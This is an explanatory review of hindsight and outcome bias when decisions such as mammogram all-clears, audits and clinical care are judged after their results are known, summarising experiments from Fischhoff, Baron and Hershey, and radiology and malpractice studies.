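# Hindsight and outcome bias in after-the-fact review of automated and assisted decisions

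## Judging a decision after its result is known

Retrospective review is the examination of a decision after it has taken effect, usually by someone who knows how it turned out. Hospitals review missed diagnoses this way, courts review surgeons' conduct, and accident investigators review pilots' choices. In prior approval, a person checks a proposed decision before it takes effect, when nobody can know the result. The two reviewers may have the same training and the same documents, but only the later one knows the result. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected evidence that knowing the result changes how foreseeable it looks and how good the decision seems.

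A radiologist at a breast-screening clinic reads a mammogram with the help of software that scores each image for suspicion. The score is low, the radiologist sees nothing alarming, and the clinic sends the woman an all-clear. This is an assisted decision, because a person made it after seeing an algorithm's output. If the software sent all-clears by itself, with no radiologist choosing, each would be an automated decision. Fourteen months later the woman finds a lump, and it is cancer. The clinic asks a senior colleague to look at the old image and judge whether the radiologist should have called her back, which is retrospective review. If the colleague had instead countersigned the all-clear before the letter went out, that would have been prior approval, and the colleague would have seen the same image and score without knowing about the cancer.

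Whether the radiologist decided well depends on what she could have known that morning and how she used it. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 women with an image and a score like this one turn out to have cancer, and that the clinic's rule is to call women back once the figure reaches 30 in 1,000. Then the all-clear was the right decision for all 1,000 women, including the 5 who had cancer. The decision analyst Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey (1988) quote in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, called a decision a bet and held that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds".

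The senior colleague can go wrong in two ways. Knowing about the cancer, he can look at the old image and conclude that the chance must have looked more like 60 in 1,000. This is hindsight bias, which means judging a result to have been more foreseeable than it was because one knows that it happened. The radiologist then looks careless even if the colleague applies the clinic's rule fairly, because 60 is well over the rule's threshold of 30. Or he can accept that the figure was 5 in 1,000 but misjudge the merit of the decision, rating it below an identical decision about a woman who stayed healthy.

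An outcome effect is any change in the rating of a decision that comes from learning its result. Part of the effect may be justified, because the result can be evidence about how the decision was made. If a colleague reviewing a radiologist's work doesn't know how long the radiologist spent on an image, a missed cancer gives him some reason to suspect a hurried glance. Outcome bias is the part of the effect that goes beyond what the result justifies as evidence.

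### Fischhoff's experiments on foreseeability

Roese and Vohs, in their review *Hindsight Bias* (2012), describe the bias as an "inability to recapture the feeling of uncertainty that preceded an event" and report more than 800 scholarly papers on it. The research began with Baruch Fischhoff's doctoral dissertation. In *Judgment and Decision Making*, a collection of his papers, Fischhoff traces the work to two things he had read. One was an essay by the psychologist Paul Meehl on why he did not attend case conferences, the meetings at which clinicians discuss a patient. The other was Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which described how people blamed the navy's commander for missing signals that were buried in noise before the attack.

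Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), the paper that came out of the dissertation, contains three experiments. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and at home in the mountains, while the older British commanders knew only war on the plains. The war had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different ending, so three of them read a false one. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

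Students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among those who believed in it, and the probability of each kind of stalemate rose by about 15 points. The probabilities that the four groups gave to their own endings add up to about 171%, although only one of the endings could happen. With 20 students in a group, any single figure is shaky. But Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on four different events, and the ending that readers believed in gained probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

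Raising an estimate after learning the outcome is not obviously an error. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare, and Fischhoff granted that raising the estimate could sometimes be proper. His other two experiments answer most of this objection. In one, he gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They had little success, and knowing the ending still raised their estimates for it by 9.2 points. In the other, he asked another class to guess the answers of students elsewhere who knew no ending. Anything the ending taught about mountain warfare could not justify a higher guess, because the students elsewhere had not learned it. Students who knew an ending still guessed higher for it than students who made the same guess without knowing one, for 14 of 16 endings and by 8.7 points on average.

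That last task is very close to what the clinic asks of its senior colleague, who has to say what a reader who didn't know about the cancer would have seen. Asking the radiologist may not help much. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to things they believed had happened, and lower ones to things that had not.

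Direct repetitions of the 1975 experiments are few, and their results are mixed. FORRT, an open-science group, lists three in its atlas of replications, under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found the bias, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.60. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual answers; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered replication of the same experiment with 431 Brazilians, found no significant difference, and pooling all the comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024. Its reported result is worded almost identically to the Brazilian one, and both studies also looked at depressive symptoms,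 so they may describe the same data. The evidence for hindsight bias in general does not depend on this one design, in which people with no stake in an obscure event read one added sentence about it. But the 10 points found in 1975 are a poor guide to how large the bias will be in any other setting.

### Baron and Hershey's experiments on merit

Hindsight bias alone could make reviews unfair. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey wanted to know whether the result of a decision would still affect how people rated it when knowing the result could not change their estimates of the probabilities. They distinguished what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. If the judge knows everything the decision maker knew, plus only the result, the judge can learn nothing from the result about the quality of the decision. Any effect the result then has on the rating is outcome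 bias.

In one study, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated "the quality of thinking" behind 15 decisions, each described with its odds. They used a scale from 3 (clearly correct, the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The physician's decision averaged 0.85 in the version where the man lived and −0.05 in the version where he died. Across all the matched pairs, students rated the successful case higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time. The other ratings were equal, and many students said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

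Baron and Hershey then asked the last eight students whether they should take results into account. Seven said no, although all seven had done so, and one was unsure. Four of the eight were confident that they had not taken results into account, but all four had.

Results also affected how people judged gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where they had no reason to suspect missing facts, as students may have in the medical cases. In one example, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a wider scale, from 30 to −30, people rated his choice of the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the gamble's result affected the rating, which was 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

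Another objection is that a death during surgery is evidence about the surgeon. To address this, Baron and Hershey told another group that the physician who makes the decision never performs the operation and has no say over who does. Ratings of the decision and predictions of the physician's future competence were still more favorable after a good result, even when Baron and Hershey excluded answers from people who thought results should count.

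In the last of the five experiments, the worse decision had the better result. Students in a class on decision making imagined a partner choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one condition the partner drew from the unknown deck first, lost, switched to the half-red deck and lost again. Switching was sensible, because a black card is some evidence that the unknown deck holds few red ones. In another condition the partner won with the unknown deck, switched anyway and won again, though switching was not sensible after a win. After seeing the results, 13 students became more willing to let the winning partner choose for them again and 1 became less willing. For the losing partner, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

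### The replication of 2023 and the data of 2025

The original heart-surgery study had only twenty students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the case with 692 people online, after registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember and copy an earlier answer. The original effect sizes for this case were 0.21 when the patient made the decision and 0.53 when the physician did. In the replication they were 0.77 and 1.10. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues warn that effect sizes from the two designs are not directly comparable, but there is little doubt about the direction of the effect. The average rating was 1.78 after a success, close to "correct, all things considered", and 0.68 after a death, somewhat short of "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". Both averages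 are positive, so raters did not typically call the operation a mistake when the man died.

The finding that people judge decisions by their results even when they think they shouldn't also replicated, on thinner evidence. Only 44 participants said that results should definitely or probably not count, and they still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96). More surprisingly, few participants held this view, though seven of Baron and Hershey's eight students had. Most of the online participants endorsed the use of results, with averages between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly describes the 44 as the people who think outcomes important.) Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the ratings they had just given. They had also needed to pass a quiz that asked whether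 the operation had succeeded, which could have hinted that the result was supposed to matter. Even so, a clinic cannot assume that its reviewers share the decision analyst's view of a good decision and merely fail to apply it.

The result affected ratings more when a physician decided for a patient than when the patient decided. After a success, raters judged the two decisions about the same (1.81 for the physician's and 1.76 for the patient's), but after a death they gave the physician's 0.45 and the patient's 0.90. In explaining their ratings, 29 people objected on ethical grounds after a death that the choice belonged to the patient, not the physician, compared with 16 after a success. That objection is equally valid whatever the result, so the bad result seems to have led people to look for it. Neither study included a group that learned no result, so it is unclear how much of the gap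 between ratings after success and after death is credit for success and how much is blame for failure.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a third, larger sample. It contains answers by 2,058 American adults to about 500 questions, collected to build language-model simulations of the same people. The questions included the heart operation, with a physician deciding, and ratings averaged 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death. The gap remained when the same people answered the same version again about four weeks later. But the two versions also gave different risks, with 8% of patients dying from the operation in the successful case and 2% in the failed case. Because both the result and the risk changed, the gap of 0.78 does not isolate the effect of the result. If raters gave the risk any weight, the gap underestimates that effect.

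The table shows the average ratings, on the scale from −3 to 3, for the version in which the physician decides.

| Study | Raters | Stated risk of death (success / failure case) | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 20 students, each of whom saw both versions | 8% / 8% | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 345 people online | 8% / 8% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Toubia and colleagues, first round | 2,058 US adults | 8% / 2% | 1.66 | 0.88 |
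| Toubia and colleagues, second round | the same people | 8% / 2% | 1.64 | 1.04 |

The simulated people, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, showed no significant gap. All of them rated the decision between "correct" and "clearly correct" whether the patient lived or died. This may reflect deference to doctors rather than resistance to outcome bias, since 4% of the simulations turned down a risky vaccine in another question, compared with about 45% of the humans.

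### Fairness and usefulness

None of these raters was a professional reviewer, and none of the decisions they rated involved an algorithm. The software in the screening clinic could make a review more or less fair. Its score records how suspicious the image looked before the result was known, the kind of earlier judgment that Fischhoff's students could not reconstruct. But reviewers can also hold the score against the radiologist, whether she followed it or went against it. So it is an open question whether people who know the result judge assisted and automated decisions fairly.

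A second question is whether review after the result is known still has an advantage over prior approval, given that knowing the result distorts judgment. A clinic could avoid that distortion by relying on prior approval and never looking back. But the colleague who countersigned the all-clear would then go on believing it was right, and if the software were missing a certain kind of tumour, nobody at the clinic would find out. Results provide information that no advance check can have, though Fischhoff doubted that people make good use of it. A reviewer who feels that the cancer was visible all along finds nothing surprising in the case, and so has little reason to change the clinic's rules for reading images.

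## How the result changes what reviewers see in the evidence

When the senior colleague at the screening clinic looks at the old mammogram, the software's score and any notes the radiologist left, he already knows about the cancer. His verdict on her decision will depend on what he thinks this evidence showed. Knowing the result can lead a reviewer to give more weight to evidence that fits it, and can make a faint shadow on an image easier to see.

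### Weighing the items in a file

Auditors have to judge whether a client is likely to stay in business for another year. If the client then goes bankrupt, regulators, shareholders and juries may review that judgment. Anderson (2014), in *The Effects Of Hindsight Bias On Experienced And Inexperienced Auditors' Relevance Ratings*, gave 114 auditors from large international firms the file of a troubled chemical manufacturer, with as many good signs as bad ones. After reading it, they opened envelopes. A third learned that the company had filed for bankruptcy in the following year, a third that it had survived the year, and the rest learned nothing. Anderson told all of them to imagine that it was still the last day of the audit, ignore any news from the envelope, and estimate the company's chance of surviving the year.

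They then rated ten facts from the file for relevance, from 0 (none) to 6 (extremely relevant). Five were adverse, such as a good chance of losing a major customer, and five were mitigating, such as a stable outlook for the chemical industry.

| News in the envelope | Estimated chance of survival | Relevance of adverse facts | Relevance of mitigating facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 4.30 | 3.67 | 0.63 |
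| Bankruptcy | 54.4% | 4.44 | 3.39 | 1.05 |
| Survival | 67.0% | 4.28 | 3.63 | 0.65 |

All three groups gave more weight to the adverse facts than to the favorable ones. Anderson had expected this because professional standards tell auditors to look for bad signs first, and because a lawsuit after an unforeseen bankruptcy costs a firm more than losing a client. News of survival left the ratings almost unchanged. News of bankruptcy widened the gap, and about two thirds of the widening came from auditors giving less weight to the good signs. A reviewer who knows that the company failed may therefore weigh the warnings in the file fairly and still underrate the auditor's reasons for confidence.

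The evidence for this re-weighting is weak. The difference between the bankruptcy group and the group without news has p = 0.047 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and p = 0.094 on a two-tailed test. A test across all three groups gives p = 0.169. The shifts in the estimated chance of survival also fall just short of the usual threshold, with p-values of about 0.06 each on one-tailed tests. Students in simpler psychological experiments, including Fischhoff's, rated the facts that fitted a known ending as more relevant, but two earlier studies of auditors failed to find the effect. Anderson's auditors had also read the whole file before they opened the envelope, whereas a real reviewer usually knows the result from the start. The experiment therefore could not detect any effect of knowing the result on what a reader notices during a first reading.

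### Reading tracings and images

Some evidence has to be interpreted before it can be weighed, such as the tracing of a baby's heart rate that staff watch during a birth for patterns that suggest a shortage of oxygen. *Interpreting the fetal heart rate tracing* (1998) reports an experiment with 36 obstetricians. The experimenters made a second version of each of ten case histories, with the same notes and tracing but the opposite outcome for the baby. Each obstetrician reviewed both versions of two cases, a month apart. When the baby was said to have done badly, the obstetricians were more likely to find evidence of oxygen shortage (p = 0.007) and to call the decision about delivery incorrect (p < 0.001). Since the tracings in each pair were identical, only the reported outcome can explain the difference.

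A larger European study shows more clearly how far knowing the outcome can shift a reading. In *Does knowledge of fetal outcome influence the interpretation of intrapartum cardiotocography*, Reif, Schott and colleagues (2016) asked 123 clinicians at seven university hospitals to classify 42 tracings. Two months later, 93 of them classified the same tracings in a different order, this time knowing the pH of the blood in each newborn's umbilical artery. A low pH means the blood is acidic, a sign that the baby went short of oxygen. The share of "pathologic" classifications rose from 44.7% to 67.5% for the babies with the most acidic blood and fell from 23.4% to 14.1% for babies with a normal pH.

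Even without knowing the outcome, the clinicians called the tracings of the worst-off babies pathologic more often than those of the healthy ones, by 21 percentage points. Once they knew the outcome, the difference was 53 points. A reviewer who knows the outcome will think tracings distinguish babies in danger from healthy ones much better than they do, and will expect too much of the staff who had only the tracing. In the worst cases, knowing the outcome also raised the share of recommendations for urgent treatment or immediate delivery from 42.1% to 71.7%. So a midwife or doctor who waited in such a case did what most of these clinicians recommended before they knew the outcome, though fewer than three in ten recommended it afterwards.

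Knowing what is in an image can also change how well people see it, or how well they think they would have seen it, which psychologists call visual hindsight bias. Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception*, gave 16 radiologists 15 chest X-rays, each with one lung nodule and 25 levels of blur. The radiologists sharpened each image until they could detect the nodule, then blurred it again until the nodule disappeared. The two points, which would coincide if knowledge made no difference, differed significantly (p = 0.02), and the gap was larger for faint nodules. Experienced and less experienced radiologists did not differ. When the radiologists repeated the task after a warning about hindsight bias, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.97).

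Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, point out a weakness in this design. The radiologists controlled the blur themselves, so a radiologist who had just found the nodule might keep reporting it out of reluctance to change the answer, without seeing it any better. It is also unclear whether the warning changed what the radiologists saw or only how they answered.

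Schill and colleagues therefore tested accuracy instead of asking people when they could see something. Each mammogram contained either a mass or a calcification (a deposit of calcium), and radiologists viewed it for three seconds, then rated their confidence in which it was. Every image appeared at five levels of visual noise, from none to 45%. Some blocks of images started clear and became noisier, and others started noisy and became clearer. At each level, six images appeared in random order, so a radiologist could not just repeat the previous answer.

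At the highest noise level, radiologists scored 0.60 when they had already seen the clear versions and 0.55 when they started with the noisy ones (p = 0.005). The score is the probability that a randomly chosen image with a calcification gets a higher "calcification" rating than a randomly chosen image with a mass, so guessing gives 0.50. The gain was small, and averaged over all noise levels, the scores did not differ. Schill and colleagues report 40 readers in their abstract but 34 in the methods section and statistics. They tested whether radiologists could name an abnormality they knew was there, which is easier than noticing one during screening.

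Still, the finding is a problem for the common practice of relying on a reviewer's report that he can see the tumour on the old image. If earlier knowledge really improves vision, that report may be honest and correct, but the reviewer has an advantage over the radiologist because he knows what he is looking for. His report is good evidence that the tumour left a trace on the image, but much poorer evidence that someone without his knowledge should have spotted it.

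Knowing the location can also mislead reviewers. In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016) had 12 radiologists read the same 40 chest X-rays twice, two weeks apart. Half of the films were abnormal. Before the first reading, the radiologists were told only that the patients had been coughing for more than three weeks. Before the second, they were told that each film had been reported as normal, that each patient was found to have a lung tumour six months later, and which lobe it was in. On the second reading, they marked more of the real lesions in the right place, but they also marked more harmless spots inside the named lobe and fewer outside it. They were no better at judging whether a film was normal or abnormal. Littlefair and colleagues called the first reading the defendant's and the second the expert witness's, because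 an expert in a malpractice case typically knows where the tumour was found.

### What counts as a missed cancer

Breast screening lets researchers measure these effects outside the laboratory. An interval cancer is one that emerges after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due, like the cancer in the clinic's case. Many programmes re-examine the earlier mammogram to see whether the radiologists made a mistake. Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, describe the usual categories. A true interval cancer is invisible on the screening image but visible on the one taken at diagnosis, and an occult cancer is invisible on both. A cancer with minimal signs left something on the screening image, but too little to justify calling the woman back. A missed cancer was visible, but the radiologists overlooked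 or misread it. Across the reviews they collected, reviewers classed 13.6% to 35% of interval cancers as missed, and in most reviews the figure was 20–25%.

That figure depends on how the images are reviewed, so it can't simply be read as the radiologists' error rate. Houssami and Hunter describe a study by Ciatto and colleagues in which six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart. Twenty came from women with interval cancers and 80 were normal. In the first round the radiologists knew nothing about the interval cancers, in the second they knew some were included, and in the third they also had the images from the diagnosis. On average they classed 24%, then 33%, then 42% of the cancers as missed. Part of the rise could come from seeing the images again, because everyone went through the rounds in the same order. The sample was also small, with each of the 20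 cancers counting for five percentage points.

The Norwegian programme tried a similar comparison on a larger scale. Hofvind, Skaane and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers*, had six radiologists review 231 interval cancers. In a blinded review, with 117 cancers found at screening and 373 normal cases mixed in, radiologists working alone classed 19.9% of the interval cancers as missed, and pairs classed 23.4%. In an informed review, the figures were 35.9% for individuals and 33.8% for the group's consensus. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by 37 women, whose radiologists were judged to have made a mistake or not depending on how the programme organized its review. Changing the counting rule moved the figure even more. When a cancer counted as missed only if at least four radiologists had scored the image as probably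 malignant or worse, the figure fell to three cancers, or 1.3%. Hofvind and colleagues recommended using blinded and informed designs together for learning.

Knowing that every woman in the set had cancer can be enough to shift reviewers' judgment, even if they don't see the later images. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) describes a test by Moberg and colleagues, who mixed the screening images of 59 interval cancers with 416 others, nearly all of them normal. Three reviewers found 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers. When reviewers looked at only interval cancers, they found 27%, 27% and 25%. They still did not know where the cancers were, since one unit picked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the right one.

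A plausible reason is that reviewers can flag freely in a pile without healthy women, because no flag can be a false alarm. *Increasing prevalence expectation in thoracic radiology* (2016) supports part of this explanation. It found that radiologists wrongly flagged more normal films in some conditions when they expected more abnormal ones. In the mixed pile in Stockholm, the three reviewers also called back 3%, 8% and 11% of the normal cases. At the highest of these rates, a clinic would call back about 110 of every 1,000 healthy women. A radiologist whose clinic requires a lower rate will let through some cancers that such a reviewer would catch, because of that rule rather than her eyesight.

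Even a mixed pile differs from ordinary work if the reviewers know they are taking part in a test. In *A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases*, De Rijke and colleagues (2000) came closer to ordinary conditions by putting the old mammograms of 92 women with interval cancers into the daily workload of radiologists at two screening units in the Dutch province of Limburg. Both rereadings caught 15% of the cancers, and only one caught another 21%. A separate informed review classed 25% as screening errors and 24% as minimal signs. The blinded readers were therefore stricter than the informed panel, judged by its count of screening errors, if one recall counts as a detection, but milder if two are required.

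The two reviews largely agreed, as the blinded readers had recalled 74% of the supposed errors at least once. For the remaining quarter, two more radiologists had read the image during their normal work and, like the first ones, had not recalled the woman. Even these readers may have been more alert than usual, because recalls and false alarms in daily practice rose during the study and stayed higher after it.

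### A review in which blinded readers looked harsher

In most of these comparisons, informed reviewers found more missed cancers. A recent Norwegian review, *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the reverse. It followed up the To-Be 1 trial of 2016–2017, in which tomosynthesis, a technique that images the breast in thin layers, had not found significantly more cancers than standard mammography. The review examined whether radiologists had misread the images. Five radiologists from outside the trial first scored 239 old examinations without knowing what had happened to the women. They then met for an informed review of the 110 examinations that had preceded a cancer, with the diagnostic images and tissue findings available.

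| What happened to the woman | Examinations | Met the blinded criterion for "missed" | Classed as missed in the informed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer | 19 | 2 (10.5%) | 1 (5.3%) |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 91 | 39 (42.9%) | 17 (18.7%) |
| Next screening normal | 90 | 43 (47.8%) | Not reviewed |
| False alarm at the original screening | 39 | 35 (89.7%) | Not reviewed |

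On the face of it, blinded reviewers blamed the original radiologists about twice as often as informed reviewers did. But the two columns apply different criteria. An examination met the blinded criterion if at least two of the five radiologists gave it a score of 2 or more, and a score of 2 means "probably benign". In the informed review, the panel had to agree that there was an obvious finding at the site of the cancer. The row for normal screenings shows how little the blinded criterion demanded. Nearly half of the women who stayed free of cancer met it, a larger share than among the women who had cancer at the next screening. A criterion that picks out healthy women more often than women with cancer is not detecting missed cancers. (In the abstract, Moshina and colleagues mention scores at the cancer site, but their counts appear to include marks anywhere in either breast.)

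The informed review also had fewer chances to find errors. Moshina and colleagues counted an examination as a true negative, without discussion, if all five radiologists had given it the lowest score in the blinded round. This left the panel only 57 of the 110 cases to discuss. The panel could also place a case in one of two categories of minimal signs, and did so for 32 cases. Moshina and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of percentages, and think their blinded definition overstated the errors somewhat.

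One detail of the informed review suggests that hindsight affected it after all. The panel discussed 57 cases and reported some sign of the later cancer in all but seven. Yet blinded scoring had also marked many healthy women, so one would expect a fair number of the 57 marks to have had nothing to do with the cancer. Most of these tumours may really have left a faint trace, but one would expect the same result from five people who knew where each tumour had appeared and looked there for a sign of it.

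The blinded scores alone could have supported very different conclusions about how many cancers were missed. Of the 91 cancers found at the next screening, 57.1% count as "missed" if one radiologist's score of 2 is enough, but only 15.4% do if three radiologists have to give at least a 3. The readers also differed widely, with one giving a score of 2 or more to 16 of these examinations and another to 45.

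### Reading a rate of missed cases

A rate of missed cases can be interpreted only alongside the rate at which the same reviewers flag healthy women. Suppose that reviewers flag every cancer that was visible on the old images, a share *v* of the total, and that they flag the invisible ones as often as they flag images of healthy women, a share *n*. Then they flag a share *c* = *v* + (1 − *v*)*n* of the cancer cases, and so *v* = (*c* − *n*) / (1 − *n*). If reviewers flag 30% of the cancer cases and 10% of the healthy ones, about 22% of the cancers were visible. If they flag 30% of both, their flags give no reason to think that any were. For the blinded criterion in the Norwegian review, the formula gives a value below zero. The formula is rough, since reviewers do not catch every visible cancer, but it shows how much of a missed-case rate can be noise.

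A Swiss review, *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), included the normal mammograms needed for such a correction. It mixed 90 of them with the interval cancers so that the three radiologists would not assume there was always something to find. The radiologists worked without AI and without knowing where the cancers had appeared. If any of them found an image suspicious enough, all three discussed it, and the case counted as "potentially missed" if they then recommended further tests. Of the 119 interval cancers in the final analysis, 37 (31.1%) fell into this group. But Subelack and colleagues do not report how many of the 90 normal mammograms the panel would also have sent for tests. If it was 10%, the formula reduces 31.1% to about 23%, and if it was 20%, to about 14%. Without diagnostic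 images, they also could not check whether the suspicious spot was where the cancer later appeared. In Stockholm, two of the three reviewers of the mixed pile had chosen nearly as many wrong sites as right ones.

"Missed" also suggests that nobody noticed anything, which was often untrue in the Swiss cases. The original radiologists had discussed 23 of the 37 women at a consensus meeting and had sent 15 of them for further tests, which found no cancer. A reviewer could still criticize how the radiologists followed up their suspicions.

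Subelack and colleagues also ran the images through commercial software that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The software is not given the result, so hindsight cannot raise its score. It gave 50 or more to 51.4% of the potentially missed cancers, which supports the view that many of them had left visible traces. It also gave 50 or more to 13.4% of the cancers in which the radiologists had found nothing, and Subelack and colleagues take this as a sign that it can add to what radiologists see. But by their own figures, 13.4% of women without breast cancer score that high too, so the result gives no reason to think the software detected something in these cancers that the radiologists could not. Estimates of how many cancers AI would have caught need the same caution, even when reviewers look at the screening image before the diagnostic one. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues used that order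 in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021). It hid the cancer's location at first, but the reviewers still knew that there was a cancer.

Even so, reviewers who class a cancer as missed are sometimes picking up something that people could see without knowing the result. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening*, examined the scores that the original radiologists had recorded, before anyone knew the result, for 1,007 interval cancers that an informed panel later classed as missed or true negative. At least one of the two original readers had given a suspicious score to 21% of the missed cancers, compared with 8% of the true negatives. But for the other 79% of the cancers classed as missed, both radiologists had independently given the image the lowest possible score.

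A patient usually wants to know about one image, and she can't learn that from a rate. In Ireland, the BreastCheck Expert Reference Group's *BreastCheck Interval Cancer Report 2020* (2020) advised against reviewing all past interval cancers in order to disclose the findings, though any patient can ask for a review of her own case. That reviewer knows she had cancer and sees no normal images alongside hers unless the clinic arranges it. The Stockholm cases suggest how often the answer would depend on the reviewer. When looking at interval cancers alone, at least one reviewer picked out 20 of the 59 cancers. Only four of those were picked out by every unit under both methods. A clinic could tell those four women with some confidence that the radiologist should have called them back, but for the other 16, the answer depended on who looked and what other images were in the set.

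## How the result changes the verdict in medical case review

Once the senior colleague has decided what the old mammogram showed, he still has to judge whether the all-clear was acceptable. In malpractice cases the test is the standard of care, which *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care* (Graber, Hartz and colleagues, 2005) describes as the skill, knowledge and care that members of a profession ordinarily use in similar circumstances. The screening clinic has a numerical rule for calling women back, but most medical decisions have no such rule, so reviewers rely on their own idea of what a careful physician would have done. That idea can change when they learn what happened to the patient.

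### The same care with a different ending

In 1985 American anesthesiologists began a project to learn from the files of closed malpractice claims. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 of its cases, each involving a temporary or permanent injury to a patient. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. The reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. Each saw only one version of any case, according to Cooper (1992), *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, which reports a talk by Cheney about the experiment.

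Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the version with the more severe injury received significantly harsher ratings. In real claims files, patients with permanent injuries may have received worse care. Here both versions described the same care, so a harsher verdict is right only to the extent that the injury is evidence of something the file leaves out.

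Those patients had all been harmed, but emergency physicians have also rated cases that ended well and cases with no stated outcome. In Gupta, Schriger and Tabas (2011), *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments*, 587 American physicians rated six cases written to range from poor to outstanding care. In every case, ratings were highest after a good result and lowest after a bad one. When the care was middling, the result moved the rating by about one step, for example from "average" to "good". The effect was smaller when the care was plainly good or bad, and it did not come from a few unusually susceptible physicians.

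In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) repeated four of the six cases with 191 physicians in the Netherlands, mostly emergency physicians and the rest mainly general practitioners. The physicians were randomly told of a good result, a bad result or no result. They rated the quality of the care, said whether it was adequate, and estimated how likely a bad result had been.

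| Case, with the quality of care the researchers had intended | Care rated adequate: no result / good / bad | Estimated chance of a bad result: no result / good / bad |
|---|---|---|
| Headache (excellent) | No significant difference | 6.6% / 7.4% / 8.0% |
| Abdominal pain (good) | 84% / 88% / 44% | 14.9% / 20.0% / 32.4% |
| Trauma (below average) | 31% / 43% / 9% | 32.1% / 31.5% / 43.5% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 8% / 24% / 5% | 49.2% / 38.2% / 62.2% |

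In the abdominal pain case, physicians' verdicts depended heavily on whether they knew the outcome. Of those who didn't, 84% found the care adequate, compared with 44% of those who read that the patient's appendix had perforated.

Unlike the heart-surgery experiments, both of these studies included raters who learned no result, so the effects of good and bad results can be measured separately. In the American study, a good result raised ratings more than a bad one lowered them. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, almost the whole effect came from the bad result. Approval was 84% among raters who learned no result, 88% among those who learned of a good one, and 44% among those who learned of a bad one. In the Dutch chest pain case, most of the effect came from the good result, and the corresponding figures were 8%, 24% and 5%. The most likely reason is that approval had little room to rise in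 the abdominal pain case and little room to fall in the chest pain case.

In the headache case, the result made no difference. Plaum and colleagues suggest that all the physicians recognized the bad result as rare, whichever ending they had read. This offers careful physicians some reassurance, but committees and courts seldom review excellent care, and disputed cases look more like the abdominal pain and trauma cases.

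The result can also determine whether a trainee passes. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 supervisors of Dutch general practice residents six cases with two plausible diagnoses each. In one, a resident treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version and deteriorated from an undiagnosed clot in the other. Across the six cases, residents averaged 6.26 out of 10 after good results and 5.25 after bad ones, on a scale where 6 is the lowest passing grade. The resident made the same omission in both versions, so either the grades after good results were too high or those after bad results were too low.

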